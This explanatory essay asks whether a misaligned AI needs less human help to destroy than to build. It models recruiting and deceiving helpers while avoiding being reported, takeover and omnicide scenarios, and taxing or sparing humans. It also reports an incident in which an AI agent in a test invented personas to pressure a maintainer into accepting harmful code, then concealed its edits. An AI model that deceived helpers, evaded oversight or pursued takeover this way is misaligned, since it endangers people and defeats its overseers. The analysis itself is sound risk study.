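# How much human help a misaligned AI would need to destroy, and how much to build

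## What the argument says

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The harm it could do depends partly on its own abilities and partly on how much help it could get from people. How much help it needs depends on its goal.

Suppose one misaligned AI aims to cut off a city's electricity and another aims to supply it for thirty years. The first has to succeed only once, and a few people with the right access might be enough. The second needs operators on every shift, crews to mend the lines after storms, factories that make spare parts, and people to train the next generation of all these workers. A blog post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, makes the same point about AI systems' own power, which comes from a grid with plants that people run and countless parts that break and need replacing.

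The argument generalises from this pair in four premises:

1. Reaching a destructive goal needs few people, for a short time.
2. Reaching a constructive goal needs many skilled people, for a long time, until machines replace them.
3. An AI that is short of human help can therefore reach destructive goals earlier.
4. So destructive goals are the more dangerous ones for a misaligned AI to have.

AI would have fully replaced people, as in premise 2, once AI systems could keep growing their own population even if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee call such systems self-sufficient AI.

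No published work appears to combine all four premises. Different writers make these claims separately, and some of them would reject the conclusion. The AI Impacts post comes closest. It argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself, because it needs people to run the power grid and make its chips. It adds that getting every person with a relevant skill to cooperate looks much harder than persuading a smaller, selected group. This provides much of the support that premises 1 and 2 need. But the post treats an AI that destroys itself along with humanity as a lesser worry than one that kills to gain power, so it doesn't support premise 4. *One does not simply replace the humans*, a forum post about the logistics of machine production, argues that keeping humans around would probably help an AI achieve an arbitrary goal, and treats the goal of killing all humans as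 a separate case.

Premise 3 follows from the first two if the AI is short of help and if we compare the two goals at the same level of ability. The step from premise 3 to premise 4 is weaker, because it depends on two things that we can't learn by counting helpers. Suppose an AI could reach a destructive goal ten years before it could reach a constructive one. That difference matters a great deal if people would use the ten years to find and correct an AI with the constructive goal, but much less if training hardly ever produces an AI that has destruction as its final goal.

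### Destructive and constructive goals

A goal is destructive if destroying something fully achieves it, whatever happens to the AI afterwards. A goal is constructive if achieving it requires building, maintaining or using things over a long time, so the AI or a successor must keep working.

These definitions classify a goal by where it ends, so they can differ from the ordinary sense of the words. Keeping a city dark for thirty years counts as a constructive goal, even though it sounds destructive, because repair crews would set to work soon after the first outage and the AI would have to keep defeating them for three decades.

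A constructive goal can also include destruction as a step. An AI that aims to generate as much electricity as possible for a century might flood a valley full of villages to make a reservoir, but the flooding would gain it nothing without turbines and somebody to run them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives a bleaker example. It sorts scenarios in which all or almost all humans die by who, if anyone, intends the killing. In one, two AI systems take control of the internet and many of the world's robots, and win a war with the help of human allies. The survivors live comfortably under them for a while. Then the AI systems, still pursuing their original purpose of running companies, quietly build a robot fleet large enough for an economy that needs no people. They kill the remaining humans only after that, to use them and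 the rest of the biosphere as fuel and building material for a new generation of AI. Their goal is constructive throughout, so they need the robots in place before they kill the people whose work the economy depends on.

A destructive goal is still destructive if it takes long preparation. In *One does not simply replace the humans*, an AI with the goal of killing everyone makes itself useful to people while it follows a long-term plan. It may need years of human help before it acts, in which case premise 1 is wrong about it, but it needs no upkeep once everyone is dead.

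### What counts as help

Human cooperation means anything people do that a plan needs, whatever their reasons. They may share the plan's aim, do it for the money, or act because the AI has deceived or threatened them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers a rogue AI that still depends on human labour, and suggests that it could pay individuals or companies to complete tasks, covertly influence leaders and public opinion, and hide its goals from people more powerful than itself.

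In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, people help the AI systems for a mix of motives. A robot brings a bag of cash to an employee of an AI company, who copies out the code of an advanced system, partly for the bribe and partly out of fear of what might happen if they refuse. A robotics company has already supplied the robots at a discount as a publicity stunt, without knowing where they would end up. When the war comes, a sizeable minority of humanity chooses to side with the AI systems.

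Non-interference, unlike help, requires no action from people, only that they don't stop the plan. The survivors in that scenario contribute nothing to the robot economy that replaces them. They fail to notice it because they no longer have the power to investigate. Counting helpers leaves out this kind of dependence, since a plan with ten helpers may still need millions of other people not to notice, or not to act in time. Constructive goals seem to need more non-interference. As AI Impacts points out, people could detect an AI that was practising chip manufacture or maintaining its own grid much more easily than one that was lying about its goals.

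To compare plans, we need to know how many people must help, how skilled they must be, how long they must help, and how much they must know about the purpose. The entries below give rough answers for the two electricity plans. They illustrate the premises but are not evidence for them.

| Measure | Cutting off a city's electricity | Supplying it for thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| How many people | A few | A whole workforce, with its suppliers behind it |
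| How skilled | Expert in one or two things, or simply in possession of access | Expert in many trades, some of which take years to learn |
| For how long | Hours or days | Thirty years, with successors for everyone who retires |
| How much they must know | That they are causing a blackout, unless the AI deceives them | That they are supplying electricity |

The last row is a problem for the argument, because a plan that needs five people may be harder to staff than one that needs five thousand who are already at work. An engineer who keeps the grid running for a misaligned AI is doing her ordinary job, and she has no reason to refuse unless she learns what the power is for. The people who help to cut the city off must either accept what they are doing or fail to understand it. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes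 the psychologist Steven Pinker on a related difficulty. Pinker objects that a human villain who builds robots for mass destruction would need co-conspirators of "perfect secrecy, loyalty, and competence", and would still have to escape betrayal, blunders and bad luck. An AI that can deceive its helpers would avoid some of these difficulties, but hardly all of them.

### Why a harmless goal might call for endless resources

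Nobody is likely to give an AI the goal of using up resources for centuries. The worry that an AI would do so anyway rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals favour the same intermediate aims, such as survival and more resources. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* argues that an AI will probably do better at whatever it is aiming for if nobody can turn it off, and that control of the whole world would help with almost any aim. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) similarly says that power and resources generally raise the chance that an AI achieves its final goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide, summarises Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made ten, it can always do slightly better by becoming more certain that there really are ten, and it never does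 better by stopping. Each further check could use more instruments and computing power, so a goal that sounds limited becomes a constructive goal with no end. But the guide also notes that long-term investment is less worthwhile for an AI with a short time horizon or a goal that takes few resources to fulfil. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that the mathematical results on power-seeking concern optimal policies in certain models of decision-making, which trained AI systems need not follow.

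Most writers have worried chiefly about constructive goals because of instrumental convergence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) bases his case on AI systems that seek power because it helps them pursue their objectives, and the catastrophe he describes is the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He contrasts this with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, where the damage does not actively resist being cleaned up. Premise 4 goes against this focus on constructive goals.

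Instrumental convergence also supports the argument less than one might expect. An AI with a destructive goal can use extra resources only until the destruction is complete, so it has less reason to gather them and people have less to notice, which favours premise 3. But instrumental convergence is also the usual explanation of why an AI with some unrelated goal would kill people, and AI Impacts observes that this explanation is weaker for an AI without long-term goals. Anyone who defends premise 4 therefore has to explain where a final goal of destruction would come from, perhaps from faulty training or from a person who put it there.

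### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

The dispute over the argument is about disasters much larger than a blackout, such as the release of an engineered pathogen. Whether premise 1 is true depends on which outcome the AI is trying to bring about.

Mass death is the death of a great many people, however many survive. Sienicki and Sienicki define collapse as a large and persistent loss of the organisation, industry and technology that sustain global civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humans lose all meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way of regaining it, though they may be numerous and prosperous. Extinction is the death of every human, so a catastrophe that killed billions but left any survivors would not count. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the next. People live in scattered places, they depend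 on infrastructure to different degrees, and some could adapt after the institutions around them were gone.

Premise 1 looks strongest for mass death. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a single action in a sufficiently vulnerable system could set off failures that continue through existing dependencies, so the AI would not have to remain active. They add that anyone who claims this must name the action, how the failures would spread and which barriers would fail. It is less clear whether the premise holds for collapse. Starting a collapse might take few people, but survivors rebuild, and an AI that wanted the collapse to last might have to prevent rebuilding for generations. The difficulty with extinction is that a plan that kills most people may not reach the last survivors.

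Permanent disempowerment hardly fits premise 1. As long as humans are alive and could take back control, something has to keep them from doing so, which makes permanent disempowerment a constructive goal, like keeping a city dark. It may also involve an enormous amount of human cooperation. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual route on which people and institutions hand over one decision after another because automated systems seem more capable or reliable. Each transfer may be reasonable, and everyone involved helps willingly without intending the result.

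This also affects premise 4. If a handful of helpers is enough to cause mass death but not extinction, then the comparison is between mass death soon and permanent disempowerment later, and it is not obvious which we should fear more.

### Where opinions divide

People disagree about different premises of the argument. Some accept all of it and think destructive goals are the most dangerous because they require so few people's help. Others think that needing humans restrains an AI with long-run goals. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives an economic version of this view, in which a far-sighted AI has reason to preserve and even nurture productive people, while a short-sighted one takes resources in more harmful ways. A third group thinks long-run goals are just as dangerous, only later, because the restraint ends once AI can do all the work that humans do and robots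 can run the whole supply chain. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) identifies these two developments as ending the dependence. A fourth group rejects premise 1 for the worst case because they think killing everyone also takes a great deal of help, a view that is relevant to a study of extinction by the American research institute RAND.

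## The view that destructive goals are the most dangerous because few people need to help

The strongest case for premise 4 starts with how many people have to agree to help. A destructive plan that needs only one helper can use anyone who agrees, out of all the people the AI can ask. A constructive plan needs a long chain of workers, and a refusal at almost any link can hold it up. Destruction also needs no further help once it has happened, while construction depends on workers who can quit at any time. And an AI that doesn't care about its own survival has no reason to spare the people who keep it running.

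### Needing anyone and needing everyone

Suppose that 1% of people would help with a destructive plan, and that the AI asks 1,000 people at random. Each of them has a 99% chance of not helping, so the chance that nobody helps is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. The chance of at least one helper is therefore

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%.

On average the AI would find ten. If it needs five helpers instead of one, its chance of finding them is still about 97%.

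Now suppose that a constructive plan depends on 100 people who must all comply, and that each of them does so with a probability of 99%. These people are far more obliging than the ones in the first example, and yet the chance that all of them comply is only

0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

If the plan depends on 1,000 such people, the chance falls to 0.004%, the same as the chance that the AI finds nobody to help with the destructive plan. Adding people makes a plan more likely to succeed if help from any one of them is enough, and less likely if the plan needs them all.

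But the second calculation underestimates a constructive plan's chance of getting enough help, because it treats every worker as irreplaceable. Suppose each of the 100 posts has one substitute, who also complies with a probability of 99%. A post then stays empty only if both people refuse, which happens one time in 10,000, and the chance of filling every post rises from 37% to 99%. The need to fill every post remains a serious obstacle where the necessary skills are so rare that there are no substitutes, or where people refuse together, as in a strike, when the substitute stays home for the same reason as the worker.

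Both calculations assume that people decide independently. That assumption can fail for destructive plans too. If nearly everyone shares the same horror of killing, asking a thousand people may be little more likely to produce a willing helper than asking one.

### People who would destroy the world if they could

The 1% figure is only an illustration, and it is probably much too high for the share of people who would knowingly help with mass killing. The closest thing to research on the real figure is work on omnicidal people, who would kill everyone if they had the means.

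The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) argues that scholars have written too little about who might actually use the most dangerous technologies. It compares a world where nearly every citizen has access to many kinds of weapons that could destroy the world with one where there is a single such weapon, which only a quarter of the population can access. If nobody in the first world would ever use the weapons but one person in the second would, the second world is destroyed, even though it looks safer judged by technology alone.

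Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives a reason to expect that such a person always exists. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would then destroy cities out of hatred or delusion, others for revenge or extortion, and a few just to see what would happen. Any one person would be unlikely to do this, but in a whole population someone almost certainly would, and Bostrom thinks that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. He calls the people who would act to destroy civilisation, even if they suffered greatly for it, the "apocalyptic residual". His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become much stronger. He considers it an open question whether this is true.

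Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residual. If the share were exactly one in a million, it would include about 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. At that rate, an AI that asked 1,000 people at random would have a 0.1% chance of finding a willing helper, and it would have to ask about three million to raise the chance to 95%. A widely used AI system could perhaps hold that many conversations, though no human conspirator could.

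Other people might help for different reasons. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* mentions people who would like superintelligent entities to replace humanity and who might deliberately release a self-preserving AI. Because these people want a successor, they would have more reason to help an AI that intends to outlast humanity than one that would perish with it.

Ćirković, in a reply to Bostrom, proposes using deradicalisation to shrink the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to devastate civilisation. Bostrom expects little from this, and estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk by something like 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many willing people it would take to devastate civilisation with some future technology, and he treats each power of ten within a range as roughly equally likely. Halving the residual moves it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which is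 10% of a range three powers of ten wide and 5% of a range six wide. Halving the share of people who would help an AI also makes little difference when the chance of finding one is already high. If only 0.5% of people would help instead of 1%, an AI that asks 1,000 people still finds a helper 99.3% of the time.

Bostrom is more hopeful about the early years of a dangerous technology, when only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory could misuse it. Screening applicants for those jobs more closely could then make a real difference, because the AI would have few possible helpers.

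His paper supports premise 1 only if a single act does most of the damage. He describes a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to make one small nuclear bomb, and thinks most cities would probably survive in a world where that was possible. If the same five people could release something that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would fall within a few years. He counts as devastation any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. That threshold is far short of extinction, so his argument shows at most that a few people might be enough for mass death or collapse.

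Bostrom's cases also differ from that of a misaligned AI because his destroyers have both the motive and the means. An AI that does the planning has its own motive and needs people only for what it can't do. It might also give a willing person some of the knowledge they lack, but that person would still need practical skill, which researchers have tested in a laboratory trial.

### Help that ends and help that has to continue

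Someone who helps a misaligned AI destroy a city cannot undo the destruction if they regret it the next morning, but a worker who regrets keeping the AI's power plant running can stop turning up. The longer a constructive plan takes, the more chances people have to find out what their work is for and refuse to continue.

In the earlier example, the AI has one substitute for each of 100 posts and a 99% chance of filling all of them. If it has to fill them afresh every year for thirty years, its chance of filling all of them every time is 0.9999^3000, or about 74%. Falling short one year need not ruin the plan, since the AI could find replacements and carry on, but it would still have to fill the posts again each year.

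Constructive and destructive plans also differ in when other people can interfere. People who discover a thirty-year constructive plan in its twelfth year can still prevent the remaining eighteen years of work, but they can stop a destructive plan only if they discover it during preparation. According to Bostrom, whether a state could intercept someone in that period depends on how long the preparation takes, how visible it is, and whether anyone can tell it apart from activities that we want to allow.

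Preparation can take a lot of continuing help. Suppose Bostrom's five-person team has to work for a year, and each member has a 1% chance every month of quitting or talking. The chance that all five last the year is 0.99^60, or about 55%. People can leave a slow destructive plan until its final day, which is a weakness it shares with constructive plans. So this part of the case is convincing for small plans that are quick, but less convincing for small plans that are slow.

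### An AI with nothing to lose

Most ways societies prevent crime rely on criminals having something to lose. Bostrom argues that these methods aren't enough for sufficiently destructive technologies. Members of the apocalyptic residual would act even if they were certain to get caught, so the threat of punishment doesn't stop them.

An AI with a destructive goal could be in the same position. Its need for people to run the power grid wouldn't restrain it, and AI Impacts accepts murder-suicide of this kind as an exception to its argument. The threat of being switched off afterwards wouldn't deter it either.

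Because of instrumental convergence, even an AI bent on destruction has reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes, and to hide in the meantime. Threats won't change what it wants, but interception can still stop it. Interception is also Bostrom's remedy for people who can't be deterred. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device that sends video and sound to automated monitors, and estimates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. He acknowledges the dangers of such surveillance but doesn't weigh them against the case for it.

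Bostrom can be confident that some destructive people exist because there are billions of people and they differ from one another. This part of his reasoning does not carry over to AI systems, because a million copies of one AI model are much more alike. If the model has a destructive goal, probably all the copies do, and if it doesn't, making more copies won't produce one that does. So we can't use the near certainty that some person wants to destroy the world to estimate how often an AI would, and premise 4 depends heavily on that number.

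### People who report the request

The helper calculation leaves out what the other 990 people do after the AI asks them to help destroy something. If 1% of people would report the request, the same arithmetic gives a 99.996% chance that at least one of the 1,000 reports it. An AI that asks enough people to be nearly certain of finding a helper would then be equally likely to be reported.

The AI could ask people one at a time and stop as soon as somebody agrees. If a fraction *h* of people would help and a fraction *r* would report, then the chance of finding a helper before anyone reports is

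*h* / (*h* + *r*).

People who would neither help nor report the AI don't affect its chance of success, because asking them changes nothing. If the plan needs *k* helpers, the AI must find all *k* before anyone reports it. Its chance of doing so is [*h* / (*h* + *r*)]^*k*. This assumes that people answer at once, that there are plenty of people to ask, and that a single report ends the plan.

| Would help | Would report | Chance of one helper before any report | Chance of five |
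|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 3% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | Less than 0.001% |
| 20% | 1% | 95% | 78% |
| One in a million | 1% | 0.01% | Practically zero |

The outcome depends on how many people would help compared with how many would report. The size of the pool, which seemed to give destructive plans their great advantage, doesn't matter. If the AI openly asked for help with mass killing, far more people would probably report it than agree, which puts the AI in the second or fourth row.

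However, a single report may not end the plan, because someone has to receive it, believe it and act on it in time. A person who gets a bizarre message from a stranger may well dismiss it as a joke, and so may the police. But one credible report could lead investigators to the AI and to everyone else it has approached. The arithmetic doesn't show which is more likely, but an AI that relied on every report being ignored would take a considerable risk with each message it sent.

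### Choosing whom to ask, or not telling them

The argument therefore holds only if either the AI is good at choosing whom to ask or its helpers do not know what they are helping with.

Choosing whom to ask is difficult when willing people are very rare. Suppose that one person in a million would knowingly help, and that the AI can judge whether someone would with 99% accuracy. Out of a million people, it will probably select the one who is willing and about 10,000 who aren't. If 1% of those 10,000 would report the request, the AI has about a 1% chance of asking the helper before it asks one of the hundred or so people who would report it. That is a hundred times better than its chance if it asked people at random, but still poor. The AI would need much greater accuracy, or a group in which willing people are far more common than in the general population.

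An AI could in principle avoid this problem by deceiving its helpers. People who believe they are doing ordinary work don't need a terrible motive, and they see nothing to report. The share of people who would help might then be as high as the share who would accept any reasonable job offer. But the task has to look innocent to somebody skilled enough to do it, and an expert is more likely than a layperson to notice when something is wrong.

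Deception also makes constructive plans easier, perhaps more so than destructive ones. Bostrom discusses harms that result from many small actions, each of which slightly benefits the person who takes it. He suggests that saving less than 1% of their income might be enough to tempt half the world to take an action, even if civilisation would be devastated once that many people took it. This suggests that large numbers of people will cooperate in something disastrous if they do it for ordinary reasons and each contribution seems negligible. Torres had earlier catalogued the people who might want to destroy the world. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) recommends combining that approach with Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which starts by asking who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened, whether or not they wanted one.

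The difference between needing help from anyone and needing it from everyone therefore matters much less if helpers don't know what the plan is for. Destructive plans would still have the advantage that they can be finished quickly.

### Whether AI can persuade people to help

The most thorough evidence on AI persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations.

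In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

AI did better than all the human persuaders. The best performer in each human group won £1,000, except among the random members of the public. The selected members of the public had come through a four-round persuasion tournament with more than a thousand entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm.

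| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected members of the public | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues coached 43 of the debaters on the system that had beaten them, and compared them with an AI limited to human speed and message length, the AI's lead disappeared.

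The fourth experiment measured real donations. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

These results give the helper calculation little support because they measure how far an AI can move the average person towards a respectable opinion or a small act of charity. The calculation needs the fraction of people whom an AI could get to do something terrible, and a shift in the average reveals little about that. The participants had also agreed to take part and were being paid for their time. A gift of 21 pence costs almost nothing and breaks no law, and facts about how donations save lives are a good reason to donate. It is hard to think of facts that would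 give people a similar reason to take part in mass killing. Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI's persuasiveness may differ when the stakes are higher.

Two other findings are more relevant to plans that rely on deceived helpers. Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. However, it is easier to make someone believe a false statistic about immigration than to deceive them about the purpose of their own work.

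The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations on policy, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later. If persuasion wears off like this, plans that need help for an afternoon have an advantage over plans that need it for decades, as the argument claims. But each participant in the donation experiment had only one session, and an AI that depends on its workers could talk to them every day. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a topic for future research.

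### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, while AISI was testing seven AI models on a cybersecurity exercise, an AI sought help from a real person without having been told to. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, took actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

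In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to an open-source software project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. It needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who look after the project. The agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. After someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

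AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, but it had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs it had also worded the task wrongly, which led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the exercise. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that its actions were affecting the real world. Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* interpreted the incident in different ways. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, attributed it to how people had set up the test: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried, because similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers even though those companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

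The agent's choice of deception matters for the argument about helpers. Instead of looking for somebody who would knowingly let harmful code through, it tried to make the approval look like part of the maintainer's ordinary work. It failed because that work also includes reviewing suspicious proposals. We can't tell from one refusal how often other maintainers would refuse, and AISI says that in several of the cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

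AISI's security team detected the agent independently of the maintainer. It noticed unusual network traffic about three days after the behaviour began, and shut down every run of the test within an hour. So a plan can fail even if nobody the AI approaches reports it. But three days would be a long time if the plan were quick and the damage irreversible.

The agent was trying to complete an exercise, and a maintainer could have given the approval it sought in a few moments. Someone who helped with mass killing would have to either accept that purpose, which nobody asked the maintainer to do, or do skilled work without recognising what it was for. Hackenburg and colleagues tested neither, so *h* and *r* remain unknown for mass killing, the case that matters most.

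## The view that needing humans restrains an AI with long-run goals

A misaligned AI that could find enough helpers to kill everyone might still have a good reason not to. Jeffrey Heninger argues in the AI Impacts post that if the AI's goal takes a long time to achieve, it has to keep working after everyone is dead, and at present it would run out of electricity and chips. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson, gives a different reason, which applies even to an AI too strong for humans to resist. Such an AI can take more from people over the years if it leaves them able to produce.

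### Why killing everyone would be suicide

Heninger is answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who thinks that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dying in the same second. Heninger points out that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died tomorrow, the AI would lose the people who keep its power on, and its chips would wear out. He estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing, lasts about five to seven years. New ones come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with steps in different parts of the world that each depend on a few companies.

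The workers' knowledge may be harder to replace than their labour. Much of it exists only in the minds of engineers, who learned it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. An AI that had killed everyone would have no people to help it restart them, and its chips would last less than a decade.

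*You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, a forum post by someone who used to support Google's data-centre hardware, makes a similar case. Hardware fails so often that it needs constant repair, which most people never see. The post adds that people could be useful to an AI as insurance, because no AI can predict a chaotic world far ahead and a disaster that disabled machines might spare humans. For these reasons the post lowers one estimate of the chance that humanity loses its future to a misaligned AI, given human-level AI by 2070, from 15% to 5%. The 5% figure is a judgement rather than a calculation.

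### Ways round the dependence

Heninger accepts that an AI could potentially work out how to run the whole supply chain by itself, but it would also have to know that it could. An AI that had never made a chip would be risking its future on untested skills. Better robots would reduce that risk but not remove it, since most people have fully functional hands and still find some manual skills hard to learn.

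One reader of the forum copy of his post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI), doubts that humans have any knowledge that a future AI couldn't recreate if it could see and handle things as well as they do. Cotra gives two more specific reasons why unwritten knowledge might not protect us. Companies may train AI systems on it, because automating a skilled chip engineer's work is profitable. AI systems may also become good at learning unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and experiments. But an AI that relied on experiments after killing everyone would have to make its mistakes on ageing equipment that it couldn't yet replace.

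The AI could avoid that by practising first. Heninger replies that people would notice. They might even ask it to show that it could reproduce itself, for example by designing spacecraft that build copies of themselves, but he thinks anyone would recognise this as a dangerous request. His reply works well against secret practice. It is much weaker if Cotra is right about the profits, because then people would pay the AI to practise and see nothing alarming in it.

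The AI could also enslave the skilled people, or persuade them so thoroughly that they never refuse. Heninger doubts that it could do this to all of them, since they are scattered across the world and may have little in common. There are also many of them, and Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She and Lee discuss how an AI could manage with less skilled workers, who would wear cameras and earpieces while it told them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything humans do, although he hopes people wouldn't accept it. Using such workers would free the AI from needing experts only if it already had the experts' knowledge, so it would still have to solve the first problem.

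### An AI that does not care whether it survives

This argument assumes that the AI has a reason to avoid being destroyed. Heninger assumes this because the scenario he is criticising involves an AI with long-term goals, which it could hardly pursue once it had stopped working. He isn't sure that advanced AI will have such goals. If it doesn't, his argument no longer applies, but the AI would also have less reason to seize everyone's resources.

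He makes an exception for murder-suicide, because some humans choose to kill others and themselves. His conclusion therefore applies only to AI systems that lose something by dying. This supports premise 3, since needing people restrains an AI with a constructive goal but not one that only wants everyone dead.

An AI could also doom itself by accident. A reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* compares this outcome to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. The AI takes over a large share of the world's computers, communications and power without thinking through the consequences. Later it needs maintenance and tries to reach the right people, but nobody is left to answer. It had good reason to spare them but failed to see it. The reader suspects that AI systems able to do great harm but unable to look after their own interests could arrive sooner than more capable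 ones.

Another reader makes the opposite objection, that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would surely have foreseen the problem and made itself independent beforehand. If both readers are right, Heninger's argument applies only to AI systems that are clever enough to understand that they need people but not yet clever enough to do without them. Forecasters disagree widely about how long AI systems will remain at that stage.

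### Bandits who settle down

The economic version of the view begins with a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asks why people preferred a warlord who taxed them heavily every year to roving bandits who robbed them and left. Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, so people who expect bandits stop producing things worth stealing. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more in total by taking only part of what people make. He also gains by providing order and other public goods, because they increase the income he can tax.

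Olson calls the ruler's stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest. The ruler still takes as much as he can, raising taxes until any further increase would reduce output so much that he collected less. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects his cattle and gives them water.

Thompson applies this reasoning to an artificial superintelligence, an AI whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans. The AI in his example gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own, to make something like paperclips. Thompson then weakens the humans' position one step at a time.

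| People's position | What a self-interested AI does | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft, for instance by limiting the AI's electricity | Trades with them | Punishing it costs people less than the theft does |
| They can't punish it, but they can move to a rival AI's territory | Takes a limited share | It cares enough about the future output of people who would leave |
| They can neither punish it nor leave | Taxes them | It cares enough about their future output |
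| They face an AI that has only one chance to take anything | Pays for zinc in advance | It is patient enough to wait for delivery |

The last case works because the AI can't steal zinc that people haven't produced yet. If people expect theft, they produce only enough for themselves, and the AI has to pay first to get more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't credibly punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI cares little about the future.

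### How patient the AI has to be

A small example shows how the third case works. Suppose that the AI can seize 100 tonnes of zinc this year, but that people then lose interest in mining and it gets only 10 tonnes in every later year. Alternatively, it can tax them 40 tonnes a year indefinitely. Let *δ* be the value it places on a tonne next year compared with a tonne now. Taxing is worth 40/(1 − *δ*) in total, and seizing everything is worth 100 + 10*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Taxing is at least as good if

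*δ* ≥ (100 − 40)/(100 − 10) = 2/3,

which corresponds to a discount rate of 50% a year or less. An AI with a *δ* of 0.95 values taxing at 800 tonnes and seizing at 290, so it taxes. With a *δ* of 0.5 the values are 80 and 110, and it takes everything.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can have backups and no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against the proposal to make AI systems safer by giving them only short-term preferences, which is meant to leave them less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. If such a system became powerful and acquisitive anyway, it would be a roving bandit. Heninger sees more promise in short-term goals because he asks whether the AI would want everyone's resources at all, whereas Thompson assumes that it would.

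The example concerns theft, and the people in it survive to mine another 10 tonnes a year. To apply it to killing, we have to replace those 10 tonnes with whatever the AI could produce without people. If it could produce nothing, it spares them at any *δ* above 0.6. But if its robots could extract 60 tonnes a year from the same mines, the threshold is 60/40, or 1.5, and *δ* is always less than 1. Patience would then protect no one, because a very patient AI would care mostly about later years, when the robots bring in more than the tax.

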